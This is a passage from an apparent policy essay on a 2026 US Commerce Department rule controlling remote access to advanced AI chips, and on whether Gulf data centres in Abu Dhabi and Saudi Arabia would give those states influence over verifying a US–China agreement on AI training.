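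Washington tightened its control a year later, when a new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule, from the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, covers access to computing over the internet as well as the sale of chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide companies from China or other restricted countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, would reach the limit and use roughly a megawatt of electricity, so one medium-sized Chinese customer could bring Humain's 84-megawatt expansion under the rule.

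The bureau expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before the sale. The rule can also cover chips already in place. If G42 bought chips for an American customer and later rented them to a Chinese one, it might need new permission from Washington, even though the computers were in its own building. Companies had 90 days to work out whether their existing business needed authorisation, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

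Two law firms describe the rule's effect on the Emirates differently. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a new licence requirement for advanced chips going there, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved entities. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists only Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand as additions, but explains that the bureau also restored earlier requirements for whole groups of countries. Both Gulf states have long been in one of those groups, so they probably need licences by either firm's account. The rule's effect on Abu Dhabi depends largely on which entities are preapproved.

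G42 and Humain can send the bureau comments until 19 January 2027, like any other company. Gulf diplomats can presumably also complain in private, and a government that invests heavily in the United States will get a polite hearing. Washington can ask the owner of a Gulf data centre who its customers are and deny it the next generation of chips if it refuses to answer, but the owner has no similar right to ask an American developer what its model can do.

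This dependence need not be bad for safety. The bureau could add a condition that every frontier model in a Gulf data centre must pass an outside test, and G42 would almost certainly comply. For now the rule covers who uses the chips, and the bureau has dropped an earlier control on exporting model weights, which it never enforced. If the United States did adopt a safety policy, Abu Dhabi and Riyadh would be useful in carrying it out, but that would not give them a say in it.

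### Why an agreement would still need the Gulf

The best reply is that data centres are large, fixed and use a lot of electricity, so they are a good place to check whether countries are keeping an agreement. If the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs, each would want proof that the other was complying. Inspectors could list the largest data centres, count the chips and compare the operators' records with the electricity used. A developer that falsified its logs would have trouble explaining why 50,000 chips recorded as idle had used as much electricity as a small city.

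If the inspectors could not enter the Abu Dhabi campus, an American developer could do its forbidden training there, and China would be foolish to accept that. The agreement would therefore have to cover the Emirates, and Saudi Arabia too if Humain builds anything near three gigawatts. Both could ask for something in return for letting inspectors in, such as a seat on the body that decides what counts as a violation. On this argument, the size of their data centres would give them influence even without more technical skill than OpenAI or more courage than their customers.

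The reply is right about the need to include Gulf sites, but it is weaker on who would write the rules. Washington could make inspections a condition of its chip licences, and neither state could easily refuse. China might also distrust inspections organised by the UAE, which belongs to Pax Silica, an American alliance that aims to limit China's technology. Saudi Arabia would have a slight advantage with China if it stayed outside the alliance, though it needs the same chips.

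The agreement may never come. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The US bureau now expects records of who uses how much computing in which building. These are a small start, because an agreement on catastrophic risk would need them along with information about what customers were training. Without waiting for a treaty, the Emirates could let an independent institute test ways of checking this information in one hall of the Abu Dhabi campus and publish which methods worked and which a dishonest developer could have fooled.
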